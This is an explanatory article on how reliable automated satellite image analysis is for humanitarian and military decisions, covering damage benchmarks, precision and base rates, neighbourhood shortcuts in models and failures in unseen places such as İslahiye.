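# Reliability and error flagging in automated satellite image analysis for war and humanitarian decisions

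## How software reads satellite images, and who acts on the result

Automated satellite image analysis uses software to find, count and classify things in satellite images, such as collapsed houses, burnt villages, vehicles or aircraft. The software is nearly always a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples to match patterns of pixels to labels. After an earthquake or a bombardment, it can assess every building in a city within hours, and in a war it can cover places outside observers may not enter. Aid agencies use the results to decide where help goes first, investigators and journalists use them to document destruction, and armed forces use them to look for targets.

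The software makes mistakes, and the harm from a mistake depends a good deal on whether anybody notices it in time. Reliability therefore covers both how often the output is wrong and whether an error flag (any signal that a result may be wrong) reaches the person making the decision. Understanding either requires some idea of what a satellite records, how a picture becomes a map, and what the usual accuracy figures measure.

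### What the satellites record

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Their pictures look like ordinary aerial photographs, so people can check them by eye, but cloud, smoke and darkness block the view. The satellites also look almost straight down. In their survey *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), Cioppa, Blua and colleagues point out that a collapsed building shows up well from above, but cracked façades and internal collapse often do not. A building whose middle floors have collapsed under an intact roof can look undamaged even in a perfect picture, and a human expert has no advantage over a model in such cases.

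Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The best commercial satellites reach about 0.3 m. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, reach 10 m at best, according to Gascon (2025), in *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2*. A house 10 m square covers roughly 1,100 pixels at 0.3 m but only one at 10 m, and a single pixel can show a colour but not a roof edge, a hole or rubble. Methods that use free images of 10 to 20 m therefore have difficulty identifying individual destroyed buildings, as *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* notes, and many of them compensate by combining images taken over a long period, which makes them slower. Sharper images are expensive and often hard to get for regions at war.

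Satellites also vary in how often they photograph a given place. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, advertises ten imaging satellites that can revisit one location 15 times a day, but only a few places are photographed nearly that often. By the company's figures, the fleet can cover 3.5 million square kilometres a day at 0.3 m resolution, roughly a fortieth of the Earth's land. The oldest satellite, WorldView-1 from 2007, is less sharp and takes black-and-white pictures at 0.5 m, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Sentinel-2's two satellites follow a fixed timetable, passing over each point on the equator every five days at half past ten in the morning. If cloud covers a town at that hour, they can't get a clear image of it until the next pass at the earliest.

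Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud and smoke because they send out their own microwaves and record the echo. Each satellite in Sentinel-1, the free source, repeats its track every 12 days, so the two now in orbit can together cover it every six. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 Mission*, however, most land gets one image every 12 days, with six-day coverage for Europe and some other areas of special interest. When one of the earlier pair failed in December 2021, some regions had little or no coverage until April 2025. Radar images are also harder to read, because they carry a grainy noise called speckle and distort tall structures, which blurs the edges of buildings. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the most widely used collection of damage images, describes radar as a fallback for analysts when haze spoils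 the optical view, if a radar image exists.

### From image to map

The response to a tornado in Mississippi shows the whole sequence on a small scale. On 24 March 2023, the tornado killed 16 people and wrecked much of the town of Rolling Fork. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Nsutezo et al., 2023) describes how a team from Microsoft and the American Red Cross mapped the damage two days later.

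The Rolling Fork team started with a picture that a commercial satellite took on 25 March. Most damage models compare a picture from before the event with one from after. The team used only the later picture because the earlier one is often missing or years old. An old picture is misleading because a house built after it was taken also looks like a change.

Even a method that ignores the earlier image needs building footprints (outlines on a map) from before the event, because a flattened house no longer has a visible outline. For xBD, Gupta and colleagues had annotators draw the outlines on the earlier image and then laid them over the later one. For Rolling Fork, the team took 1,347 outlines from a worldwide set that Microsoft had produced with machine learning, so their model used another model's output as input.

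The building outlines then have to line up with the picture, but they often do not, because the satellite may have photographed the town from a different angle the second time. Gupta and colleagues measured the average gap between outline and wall for each disaster and shifted all the later images by that amount. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) found and corrected an offset of up to 5 m in a picture of İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the earthquakes of February 2023. An uncorrected offset of 5 m can put half the outline of a 10 m wide house over the street or the neighbour's garden, and the model then classifies that ground as if it were part of the house.

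Next the model has to learn what damage looks like in this particular scene. The Rolling Fork team marked 153 examples by hand: 34 of background, 71 of intact buildings and 48 of damaged ones. They trained a model on these and ran it over the whole image, where it put every pixel into one of the three classes. For each building they then worked out a single number:

damage share = pixels classed as damaged inside the footprint ÷ all pixels inside the footprint

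Guo and colleagues used another method to turn pixel predictions into a damage level for each building. For most of the nine models they tested, they averaged the probability of each damage level across the pixels in the building's footprint and chose the level with the highest average.

A model's confidence score is the number it attaches to its answer. People tend to read it as the probability that the answer is right, which is safe only when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. The damage share is even less reliable as a probability. Robinson and colleagues use it as the likelihood that a building is damaged, but a house that has lost a third of its roof has a share of only 33%, even though it is certainly damaged.

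Someone has to choose a threshold, the share of a building that must be classed as damaged for the whole building to count as damaged. The team's main results for Rolling Fork counted a building as damaged if any part of it fell into the damaged class. A threshold of 50% would have removed many false alarms, but also many real cases of partial damage. HASTE, the platform that grew out of this work, stores the share for each building and leaves the threshold to be chosen later, for the report (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026, *HASTE*). Two people can therefore draw maps with different damage totals from the same model output, and the colours on the maps don't show which threshold each person used.

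On 26 March the Red Cross received its map, which showed building outlines shaded from white to red. Its staff later assessed damage on the ground, and 830 of their assessments could be matched to buildings on the map. About six in seven of the matched buildings that the model had marked had major damage or worse. The model had marked four in five of all the matched buildings with that level of damage.

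Change detection compares images of the same patch of ground from different dates and needs no building footprints. *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) divides the Syrian city of Aleppo into more than 95,000 small squares and compares each square in an image from June 2011, before the fighting reached the city, with the same square on 22 later dates. Radar suits this approach because it provides a regular series of images in any weather. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) uses such a series from Sentinel-1 and reports the percentage of buildings likely damaged in each municipality. Change detection picks up construction as well as bomb damage.

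An object detection model searches the whole image for a kind of thing, such as a vehicle or an aircraft, draws a box around each candidate, and attaches a class and a confidence score. A damage map has one result for each of 1,347 known buildings, but a search for launchers in open country has no such list, so nobody can count the places where the model rightly found nothing. Cioppa and colleagues conclude that accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is unsuitable for scoring detection.

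### Who decides what

The United Nations Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, and the European Union's Copernicus emergency service publish many of the damage maps that others rely on. They assign each building a damage level, and people still do most of this by eye. For its map of the Gaza Strip of 11 October 2025, UNOSAT (2025) compared that day's images with a series going back to May 2023 and estimated that about 81% of all structures were damaged. The UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, OCHA, included a later UNOSAT figure of 82% in its *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 26 August 2026* (2026), alongside data on shelter, food and water.

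Aid agencies decide where to send search teams, how much shelter material to bring and which roads to use. Fully documented cases of automated maps being used to help make these decisions are fairly recent. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) counted two, Rolling Fork and the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, but assumed there were others. By July 2026 the Microsoft group listed 31 disasters since early 2023 for which it had supplied maps. Recipients included the World Food Programme and the American Red Cross.

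Human rights monitors decide whether the evidence supports an allegation, and journalists decide what to print. Both often need an overall damage figure more than an assessment of any one house. *Toll on Gaza infrastructure cataclysmic*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reported that as much as 60% of all buildings in Gaza had likely been damaged or destroyed, based on an analysis of Sentinel-1 radar data.

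Armed forces decide whether something is a military target and whether to strike it. The United States does part of this work through Maven, its AI programme for imagery and targeting.

A model can miss something real or raise a false alarm, and the consequences differ between relief work and targeting. In relief work, a miss leaves a family waiting under a collapsed roof while teams go elsewhere. A false alarm sends a team to an undamaged house and takes time from someone who needed help, but the team sees the mistake on arrival, which argues for a low threshold for flagging damage. In targeting, a miss leaves in place a weapon that may kill later, while a false alarm can kill people uninvolved in the fighting, with no site visit beforehand to correct the error. On 28 February 2026, an air strike hit the area of a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. Pentagon investigators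 traced it to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, according to a US press report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*.

### Counting the errors

Recall measures misses. It is the share of truly damaged buildings that the model finds:

recall = damaged buildings found ÷ all damaged buildings

Precision measures false alarms. It is the share of the model's positive findings that are true:

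precision = damaged buildings found ÷ all buildings marked as damaged

In practice, "truly damaged" means damaged according to the reference labels, which are the answers used to score a model. People usually produce these labels by looking at images, and they make mistakes too.

Precision depends on both the model and the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the area searched. Suppose a model examines 100,000 buildings, finds 80% of the damaged ones and wrongly marks 5% of the intact ones. If 2% of the buildings are damaged, the model finds 1,600 of the 2,000 damaged buildings but also marks 4,900 of the 98,000 intact ones, so about 25% of the 6,500 buildings it marks are damaged. If 40% of the buildings are damaged and the model finds and wrongly marks buildings at the same rates, about 91% of those it marks are damaged.

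| | 2% damaged | 40% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Found | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| Missed | 400 | 8,000 |
| Intact buildings wrongly marked | 4,900 | 3,000 |
| Buildings marked in all | 6,500 | 35,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 25% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The model is the same in both columns, but three out of four alarms are false in the first city and fewer than one in ten in the second. A journalist who counted the marked buildings would report more than three times the real damage in the first city and understate it by an eighth in the second. The second city's high precision also hides missed damage. Of the 65,000 buildings that the model left unmarked there, 8,000 are damaged, or about one in eight, compared with one in 234 in the first city.

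Both columns lie within the range of real cases. Mueller and colleagues report that in Aleppo in September 2016, after years of bombardment, only 2.8% of the image squares over populated areas contained a building that UNOSAT had labelled destroyed. Gaza is at the other end of the range, with 82% damaged or destroyed. In military searches, the share of targets is probably well below the Aleppo figure, since a few launchers may be hidden among many thousands of ordinary trucks and sheds.

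Mueller and colleagues give a more extreme example than the one above. In it, 100 of 100,000 images show destruction, and a model finds 90% of these but wrongly marks 15% of the rest as destroyed. The model produces 90 true findings and 14,985 false ones, a precision of 0.6%. On equal numbers of destroyed and intact images, the same model would have a precision of 86%. Much of the earlier research they reviewed used such balanced tests, and they warn that the resulting figures can give policymakers inflated expectations.

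To reach 90% precision at the same recall in the city where 2% of buildings are damaged, the model would have to cut its false alarm rate, the share of intact buildings it wrongly marks as damaged, from 5% to about 0.2%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

Accuracy is a poor guide when damage is rare. Software that marked every building in the first city as intact would be right 98% of the time and would beat the model in the table. Researchers therefore prefer a score called F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

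F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a model cannot make up for very low precision with high recall. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the first city, the model scores 0.97 on intact buildings and 0.38 on damaged ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.67. Software that marked every building intact would get about 0.5. xBD has four damage levels (no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed), so its macro-F1 averages four scores. Macro-F1 is fairer than accuracy, but it still changes with the base rate, as the table shows. It also gives misses and false alarms similar weight, which neither a rescue team nor a targeting officer would do.

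### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin with the image, which may be too coarse to show the damage, too old, or mostly covered by cloud. When Robinson and colleagues used HASTE after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in the satellite scenes of Black River. No model could have judged those buildings, so HASTE correctly records them as "unknown". Age is harder to notice than cloud, because a picture from last month looks as clear as one from this morning, and only its date shows that the street may have changed since.

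Other errors come from the model. The software can give the wrong answer even when the image is sharp and recent and the building's outline is in the right place, perhaps because the roofs look unlike those in its training examples. Guo and colleagues found that a model's assessment of a building can change when the surroundings change, even if the building's own pixels stay the same. Research on damage assessment deals mostly with model errors, and these are at best the only errors a confidence score can indicate.

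The third source is the records and procedures around the image and the model. Building footprints may come from a map that is years out of date, in which case the software will miss new housing estates. UNOSAT (2025) estimated the number of damaged homes in Gaza from the number of damaged buildings, using housing data from 2017 and a fixed rule. The rule counts all the housing units in a destroyed or severely damaged building, half of those in a moderately damaged one and a fifth of those in a possibly damaged one. The rule is open and reasonable, but the number of homes can be wrong even if every building's damage level is right.

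Minab is the gravest case of this kind so far. Years earlier, US records had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. According to 凤凰网, some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, the programme's software platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent entries. Palantir, which makes the platform, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. The analysts' observation did not reach the record behind the strike. A better image model would not have helped much, because the images already showed the change and analysts had already noticed it.

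## Benchmark tests: what high scores show and what they hide

Most published accuracy figures for damage models come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with reference labels. Researchers train a model on one part of the collection and test it on another, so anyone can compare two models on the same images. Because the score is an average over the buildings in the test images, a model can score well and still fail on the buildings that matter most to a particular user.

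### xBD and BRIGHT

The standard benchmark for optical imagery is xBD, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2019 for the xView2 prize contest. It covers 19 natural disasters from 2011 to 2019, including hurricanes, wildfires, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis, but no wars. Each place has one picture from before the disaster and one from after, with pixels less than 0.8 m wide. The dataset has 850,736 building labels but probably only half as many buildings. The counts for the separate damage levels add up to exactly half the total, which suggests that each building is labeled once in each picture. About 76% of the buildings rated for damage are undamaged.

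One damage scale covers all 19 disasters. A building with visible cracks or missing roof parts has minor damage, one with a partly collapsed wall or roof has major damage, and one that has collapsed, burned out or vanished is destroyed. Experts from NASA, the US disaster agency FEMA and the California Air National Guard reviewed random samples of the labels and corrected the 2–3% they found to be wrong.

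*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assessing building damage when cloud or smoke hides the ground. It pairs an optical image from before each event with a radar image from after it, both with pixels of 0.3 to 1 m. It covers 14 events since 2020, including the 2022 war in Ukraine, and labels 384,596 buildings as intact, damaged or destroyed. Most of the labels come from Copernicus, UNOSAT and FEMA, whose analysts worked mainly from optical images. A model's score therefore shows how much of what analysts saw in optical images the model can recover from radar. Where an agency had marked a building "possibly damaged", Chen and colleagues relabelled it as intact unless the damage was clear.

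### What goes into a score

The xView2 contest counted pixels, not buildings. Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, give the formula:

score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × F1 for damage

The damage part of the score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, so one low value reduces it sharply. The winning entry scored 0.80 overall, with an F1 of 0.93 for undamaged buildings, 0.87 for destroyed ones, 0.78 for major damage and 0.62 for minor damage. The simple baseline model that Gupta and colleagues published had found fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage, so the contest brought real progress.

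Scores have hardly changed since the xView2 competition. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared nine models that cover the main designs in use, from the xView2 winner to models published in 2026. Scored by building rather than by pixel, all nine had a macro-F1 between 0.786 and 0.822.

These figures assume that a good map of the buildings already exists, because Guo and colleagues gave the models' outputs the same footprints and compared only damage levels. In *xFBD*, Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had the five best xView2 entries find and separate the buildings themselves. A building counted as found only if the predicted and true outlines shared at least half of their combined area. The entries had scored between 0.73 and 0.81 under the contest's rules, but their F1 for whole buildings was only 0.33 to 0.40 for destroyed ones and 0.16 to 0.25 for those with minor damage. They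 tended to mark a whole row of houses as one patch of damage. The contest did not penalise this because it scored pixels, which can all be right even when the number of houses is wrong, so its scores don't show how well a model can count destroyed homes.

On BRIGHT, Chen and colleagues rely mainly on a measure called intersection over union (IoU), worked out separately for each class:

IoU = pixels rightly put in the class ÷ (pixels rightly put in it + pixels wrongly put in it + pixels missed)

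The best of the seven models had an accuracy of 96% and a mean IoU of 68%. Background raises both scores, because the mean includes its IoU of 97% and its pixels outnumber building pixels about seven to one. A company could truthfully advertise this model as 96% accurate, even though its IoU was 76% for intact buildings, 58% for destroyed ones and only 40% for damaged ones.

### Buildings that differ from their neighbours

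Damage comes in clusters because houses on the same street have usually been through the same wind, fire or shaking, and are often built the same way. The condition of neighbouring houses is therefore a good guide to the condition of any one house. A model can score well by learning this rule and making little use of how the house itself looks. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, because it works on the benchmark but fails when a house's condition differs from that of its neighbours.

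Melamed and colleagues found signs of this in 2022. They took images of the Indonesian city of Palu from before the 2018 tsunami and blended a single damaged building from the later image into each, leaving everything else intact. On these composites, called xFBD, the five best xView2 entries had F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.11 for destroyed buildings, even when counted by pixel. They also hand-picked 45 real damaged buildings with intact surroundings from xBD, and the one entry they tested on these got none right.

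Composites and 45 buildings from one disaster provide little evidence. Guo and colleagues used a larger sample, sorting all 53,850 buildings in xBD's test set by how closely each matched its neighbours, the other buildings within 64 pixels (about 30 m).

| Group of buildings | Number | Results of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Same damage level as at least 75% of neighbours | 43,056 | Right level for 94–96% |
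| Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 | 50–68% detected as damaged |
| Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 | 57–78% recognised as intact |
| Damaged, among damaged neighbours that mostly have another damage level | 694 | Right level for 38–47% |

(The remaining buildings had mixed neighbours or none.)

The models missed between 32% and 50% of the isolated damaged buildings, even though any damage level counted as a detection. Some of the variation between models only reflects how readily they label a building as damaged. The three models that found the most isolated damage also recognised the fewest intact buildings among ruins.

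These failures barely affect macro-F1, because the three groups of buildings whose condition differs from that of their neighbours make up only 3.6% of the test set. A model that got all 704 isolated damaged buildings wrong would lose 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The xView2 winner had the highest macro-F1 of the nine models, but it came fifth when Guo and colleagues averaged the results for isolated damaged and isolated intact buildings. Newer designs often use more of the surroundings, for instance by passing information between neighbouring buildings, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether they improve by assessing the building itself better or by relying more on what is around it.

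The high scores still have some value. Four in five buildings have the same damage level as the buildings around them, and the models classify about 95% of these correctly. Judging a building by its surroundings therefore matters little to an agency that wants to know which districts are worst hit, but it could seriously mislead a rescue team or an investigator concerned with a single address.

### Moving a building with its pixels unchanged

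The grouping alone doesn't prove that the neighbours cause the errors. Isolated damage might be harder to see, and some of it might be mislabelled. If even 1% of roughly 40,000 undamaged buildings were wrongly labelled as damaged, that would add about 400 false cases, many of them on intact streets.

Guo and colleagues therefore cut 500 damaged buildings out of damaged neighbourhoods, each with a 4-pixel rim, and pasted them onto open ground among intact buildings. They did the same with 500 intact buildings, placing them among buildings with major damage or worse. They pasted each building into both the earlier and the later image, so the model received the same pixels for that building as before. Every new site had at least four neighbouring buildings, and no pasted building covered an existing one. They tested seven of the nine models this way and excluded floods from the results.

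When Guo and colleagues pasted damaged buildings among intact ones, the models classified only 11–23% of the damaged buildings as damaged. They classified 73–87% of intact buildings as damaged when these were pasted among ruins. The researchers also erased the pasted building, leaving bare ground surrounded by ruins, and the models still classified 56–89% of these empty sites as damaged.

Pasting leaves unnatural edges, which could have caused the models to misclassify the moved buildings. Guo and colleagues also trained a model that received only the building and its 4-pixel rim. It still classified 90–91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged and only 4–5% of the moved intact ones, which is evidence against the edges being the main cause. The damage was visible in the building's own pixels, but the other models gave it too little weight.

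The models found 50–68% of real isolated damage, a much higher share than they found of the moved buildings, perhaps because a real ruin usually has some debris beyond the rim. The percentages for the moved buildings are therefore not error rates to expect in the field.

*GeBDA* (2026) provides separate evidence of the same weakness. Its model, which writes damage assessments as text, sometimes struggles with image tiles with mixed damage levels. The paper suggests that xBD may teach models to expect damage in clusters.

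### Two causes, and the exception of floods

The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the model that received only the building, with almost no surroundings to mislead it, still missed 38–46% of the isolated destroyed buildings. That is six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings among other destroyed ones. Guo and colleagues attribute these misses to a second cause, which is that isolated damage is rare and looks different. xBD's training data contains only 4,742 isolated damaged buildings, and a lone ruin may lack the wide field of debris that surrounds most ruins in the training data.

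A building's surroundings also carry real information about damage. Removing them lowered macro-F1 from 0.785 to 0.744 overall, with a drop of 0.09 in floods but only 0.01 in other disasters. The xBD scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a house, so a building standing in floodwater counts as damaged even if its roof and walls look sound. A model that relies on the surroundings in floods is therefore following the definition. Because of this difference between floods and other disasters, Guo and colleagues report the relocation results without floods.

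### How far building-level models help

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose keeping the existing model unchanged and adding two small ones. The first receives only the building and its rim. The second also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples these come from a different building in the same disaster, which makes them a poor guide to the answer. The second model was also trained five times as often on buildings whose labels differ from their neighbours' as on other buildings.

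For each damage level, the method multiplies the three models' probabilities, then picks the level with the largest product. In a simplified example with only two levels, "damaged" and "intact", a destroyed house stands on an intact street. The existing model gives a 30% probability of damage, the building-only model 90% and the other added model 70%. The product is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.189 for "damaged" and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.021 for "intact", so the method picks "damaged", although the existing model alone would have picked "intact". For floods, the method uses only the existing model.

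| | Existing models | With the two added models |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.786–0.822 | 0.796–0.825 |
| Isolated damaged buildings detected | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Isolated intact buildings recognised | 57–78% | 68–80% |
| Moved damaged buildings still classified as damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Moved intact buildings classified as damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| xFBD composites detected | 1–6% | 13–39% |

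The gains are largest in the artificial tests. On real buildings, the added models mainly reduce false alarms among ruins. Average detection of isolated damage across the nine models rose only from about 61% to 62%, and it fell slightly for three of them. The models still miss more than a third of isolated damaged buildings. The method needs little computing power, since each added model trains in under an hour on a single processor. Larger added models gave somewhat better results.

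Melamed and colleagues suggested retraining models on composites like those in xFBD. When Guo and colleagues tried this, the retrained model learned to spot composites, finding 88% of them, but its results on real buildings were mixed. It found 2.3 percentage points more of the isolated damage but recognised 2.8 points fewer of the isolated intact buildings.

Radar is much worse for isolated damage. Guo and colleagues tested five models on BRIGHT, whose test scenes contain 404 isolated damaged buildings. The added models detected only 7–11% of these buildings, although their macro-F1 was between 0.75 and 0.80. Even the building-only model found just 12%, so the main obstacle is probably the weak trace that one damaged building leaves in a radar image. Chen and colleagues also found that partial damage often barely shows in the kind of radar image they used. But BRIGHT has only one radar image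 from after each event. Methods that follow a place through months of Sentinel-1 images use different information, so the 7–11% figure does not apply to them.

### Disagreement about the task and the score

Guo and colleagues want benchmarks to report, alongside the overall score, separate results for buildings whose damage level matches their neighbours' and buildings whose level differs. Cioppa and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, argue that researchers have not even agreed on what the task is. Some ask whether a small crop of an image contains damage, some give every pixel a damage level, and others outline each building and grade its damage. The results are not comparable, even when the papers use the same names for the task and the score. In a yes-or-no test on crops, "no damage" can mean an intact house, half a roof at the edge of the crop or an empty field, and each empty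 field the model labels correctly raises its accuracy.

*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes a contest on BRIGHT, a collection that originally had only pixel labels. The organisers gave each building its own outline and a single damage level, so models can be scored directly on whole buildings.

Cioppa and colleagues also object to ranking models by a single number such as F1. They argue that once a field adopts one score, its methods become more alike and their results cluster together. In a recent contest on earthquake damage, the organisers recognised the top four entries because the results were so close. A good test score may also fail to carry over to other data. In a contest on detecting illegal waste dumping, every entry did acceptably on the test data, but on the contest's own data none had a higher F1 than random guessing. Cioppa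 and colleagues prefer using several scores, chosen to fit the use, and some test data that developers never receive.

A control experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that the problem in the waste-dumping example also affects damage models. They combined three ordinary models, none designed to resist the shortcut, and got a macro-F1 of 0.799. The version with their two shortcut-resistant models got 0.796. A ranking by macro-F1 would put the ordinary combination first, although it was clearly worse on buildings whose damage differed from that of their neighbours.

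The test data may also be too similar to the training data. Cioppa and colleagues could not tell from xBD's documentation whether the same regions appear in both, but Gerard and colleagues had already established that they do. All 933 pairs of test images come from disasters that also supply training images, and two of the listed disasters are the same fire near Los Angeles in November 2018. Gerard and colleagues then divided the data so that no disaster, and no area close to it, appeared in both the training and test sets, and retrained a model of the winning design. Its performance fell by roughly 20% for minor damage and by about half for major damage, but by only a few percentage points for undamaged and destroyed buildings. A score near 0.80 therefore measures performance on new streets in a disaster the model was trained on. The nine models in the shortcut study were also tested on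 disasters they had been trained on, and still missed a third to half of the isolated damage.

### What this means for war damage

Whether damage is isolated depends on the war, although Guo and colleagues expect isolated damage to be the normal case. When a missile hits one apartment block and leaves the street around it intact, a model that relies on the surroundings will tend to miss the strike. After months of bombardment, intact houses are the exceptions, and the same reliance produces false alarms. In xBD, the nine models classified 22–43% of real intact buildings among damaged ones as damaged. In a place like Gaza, such errors could inflate the count of ruined buildings and hide the few that people can still live in.

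When strikes are scattered, the concern is that models will miss damaged buildings. If the benchmark rates held in a city where missiles had hit 200 separate houses, models using clear optical images would find 100 to 136 of them, and models using a single radar image would find about 15 to 21.

Nobody has shown that the rates carry over to war damage. xBD contains none. Guo and colleagues left out BRIGHT scenes whose pre-event images they could not redistribute. This probably excluded Ukraine, whose pre-event images come from Google Earth. They leave tests on conflict damage to future work. Chen and colleagues scored their seven models on the Ukrainian scenes and got a mean IoU of 41–47%. They call the result for destroyed buildings surprisingly low and suggest that the models may have had too few examples to learn from.

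## Tests in places the model has not seen

A benchmark score near 0.80 measures how well a model maps new streets in a disaster it was trained on, but aid agencies and armies nearly always need maps of disasters that were not in the training data. Researchers test for this by leaving whole disasters out of training and scoring the model on them. The score then falls, sometimes by less than a tenth and sometimes by more than four fifths, and it is hard to predict how large the drop will be.

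### What changes from one place to another

Geographic shift is the difference between the places in a model's training data and the place where people use it. Roofs in the new place may be concrete slabs instead of tiles, houses may share walls instead of standing apart, and snow or bare trees may change how the surroundings look. The satellite may also carry a different sensor or photograph the town at an angle. Cioppa and colleagues point out that the perspective effects of an angled view make collapsed buildings hard to interpret in sharp images. Damage also varies, since a wildfire can leave little but ash and foundations, while an earthquake can leave a roof almost whole on top of the rubble.

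Chen and colleagues measured such differences in radar images by comparing the strength of the echo from intact, damaged and destroyed buildings across the events in BRIGHT. The echoes from damaged and destroyed buildings differed even between events of the same kind, such as two explosions, and differed more between kinds of disaster. Chen and colleagues suggest street layout, building materials and the angle of the radar beam as possible reasons. A model that has learned to tell damaged buildings from destroyed ones in one disaster may therefore confuse them in the next.

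The other part of the shift lies in how common damage is. When damaged houses look exactly the same in the new town but are much rarer, only the model's precision falls. If the model's probabilities were sound in the old places, simple arithmetic can correct them for the new one:

new odds = old odds × (odds of damage in the new place ÷ odds of damage in the training data)

The odds of damage are the probability of damage divided by the probability of no damage. Suppose 25% of the training buildings were damaged, which gives odds of 0.333, and 7% of buildings in the new town were damaged, which gives odds of 0.075. If the model gives a house in the new town a 60% probability of damage, its odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The corrected odds are 1.5 × (0.075 ÷ 0.333) = 0.34, or a probability of about 25%, so the house no longer counts as damaged at a threshold of 50%.

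The correction requires the base rate in the new town, which is roughly what the map is supposed to show. It also doesn't account for changes in appearance, which alter recall and the false alarm rate.

### İslahiye after the 2023 earthquake

Guo and colleagues tested three of their nine models on İslahiye, which was not in any model's training data. They used an image from 27 December 2022 and another from 7 February 2023, the day after the earthquakes. The reference labels came from BRIGHT and covered 2,496 buildings, of which 2,320 were intact, 104 damaged and 72 destroyed. BRIGHT has three damage levels, so the team merged xBD's minor and major damage into one.

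| | ChangeOS | MambaBDA | xView2 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on xBD (four levels) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 in İslahiye (three levels) | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Share of the 72 destroyed buildings found | 1.4% | 32% | 31% |
| Intact buildings marked as damaged on the snowy outskirts, out of 38 | 4 | 11 | 3 |

ChangeOS found one of the 72 destroyed buildings. Marking every building in the town as intact would have given an accuracy of 93% and a macro-F1 of 0.32, and ChangeOS did barely better than that. The maps from these models showed almost the whole town as intact.

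The two macro-F1 rows are not strictly comparable because they count different numbers of levels, though merging two levels that models often confuse should have made the task easier. Rarer damage also explains some of the fall. About 7% of the labelled buildings in İslahiye were damaged or destroyed, against roughly a quarter in xBD, and F1 tends to be lower for rare classes. But a lower base rate does not by itself reduce recall. The xView2 winner's F1 for destroyed buildings on xBD was at least 0.86, counted by pixel, which requires a recall of at least 75%, but its recall in İslahiye was 31%. Even allowing for the difference between counting pixels and counting buildings, most of that gap must come from how the buildings and their surroundings looked.

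Two features of the town made it difficult. Of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings, 75 (43%) stood among intact neighbours, compared with 10% in xBD outside floods, so a model that relies on a building's surroundings had many more chances to miss damage. Snow also brightened the ground around intact houses on the outskirts, which led MambaBDA to wrongly mark 11 of the 38 houses there as damaged.

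Guo and colleagues add two building-focused models to an existing one, and these helped more here than on xBD. With them, the three systems found 32%, 41% and 42% of the destroyed buildings, still less than half, and false alarms in the snow fell to one or two per system. All these percentages are rough because they are based on 72 buildings in one town. From sampling error alone, the true rate behind the xView2 winner's 31% could be anywhere from about 20% to 41%.

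### Holding out whole disasters

Wider tests show that İslahiye was not an isolated result. Benson and Ecker (2020) ran an early one in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*. They trained two models on 11 xBD disasters: a fairly standard network of their own and Dual-HRNet, the fifth-placed xView2 entry. They then tested both models on new images from those 11 disasters and on the eight remaining disasters.

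On familiar disasters the two models had nearly equal xView2 scores, 0.74 and 0.75. On the eight unseen disasters their own network fell to 0.44 and Dual-HRNet to 0.61, a gap that could not have been predicted from the earlier scores. Both could still find buildings, with F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.80, down from 0.83 and 0.85. Nearly all the loss was in grading damage, where their own network's score dropped from 0.70 to 0.30. *RescueNet* (Gupta and Shah, 2020) reports that another model could also locate buildings in unseen disasters but was much worse at assessing their damage.

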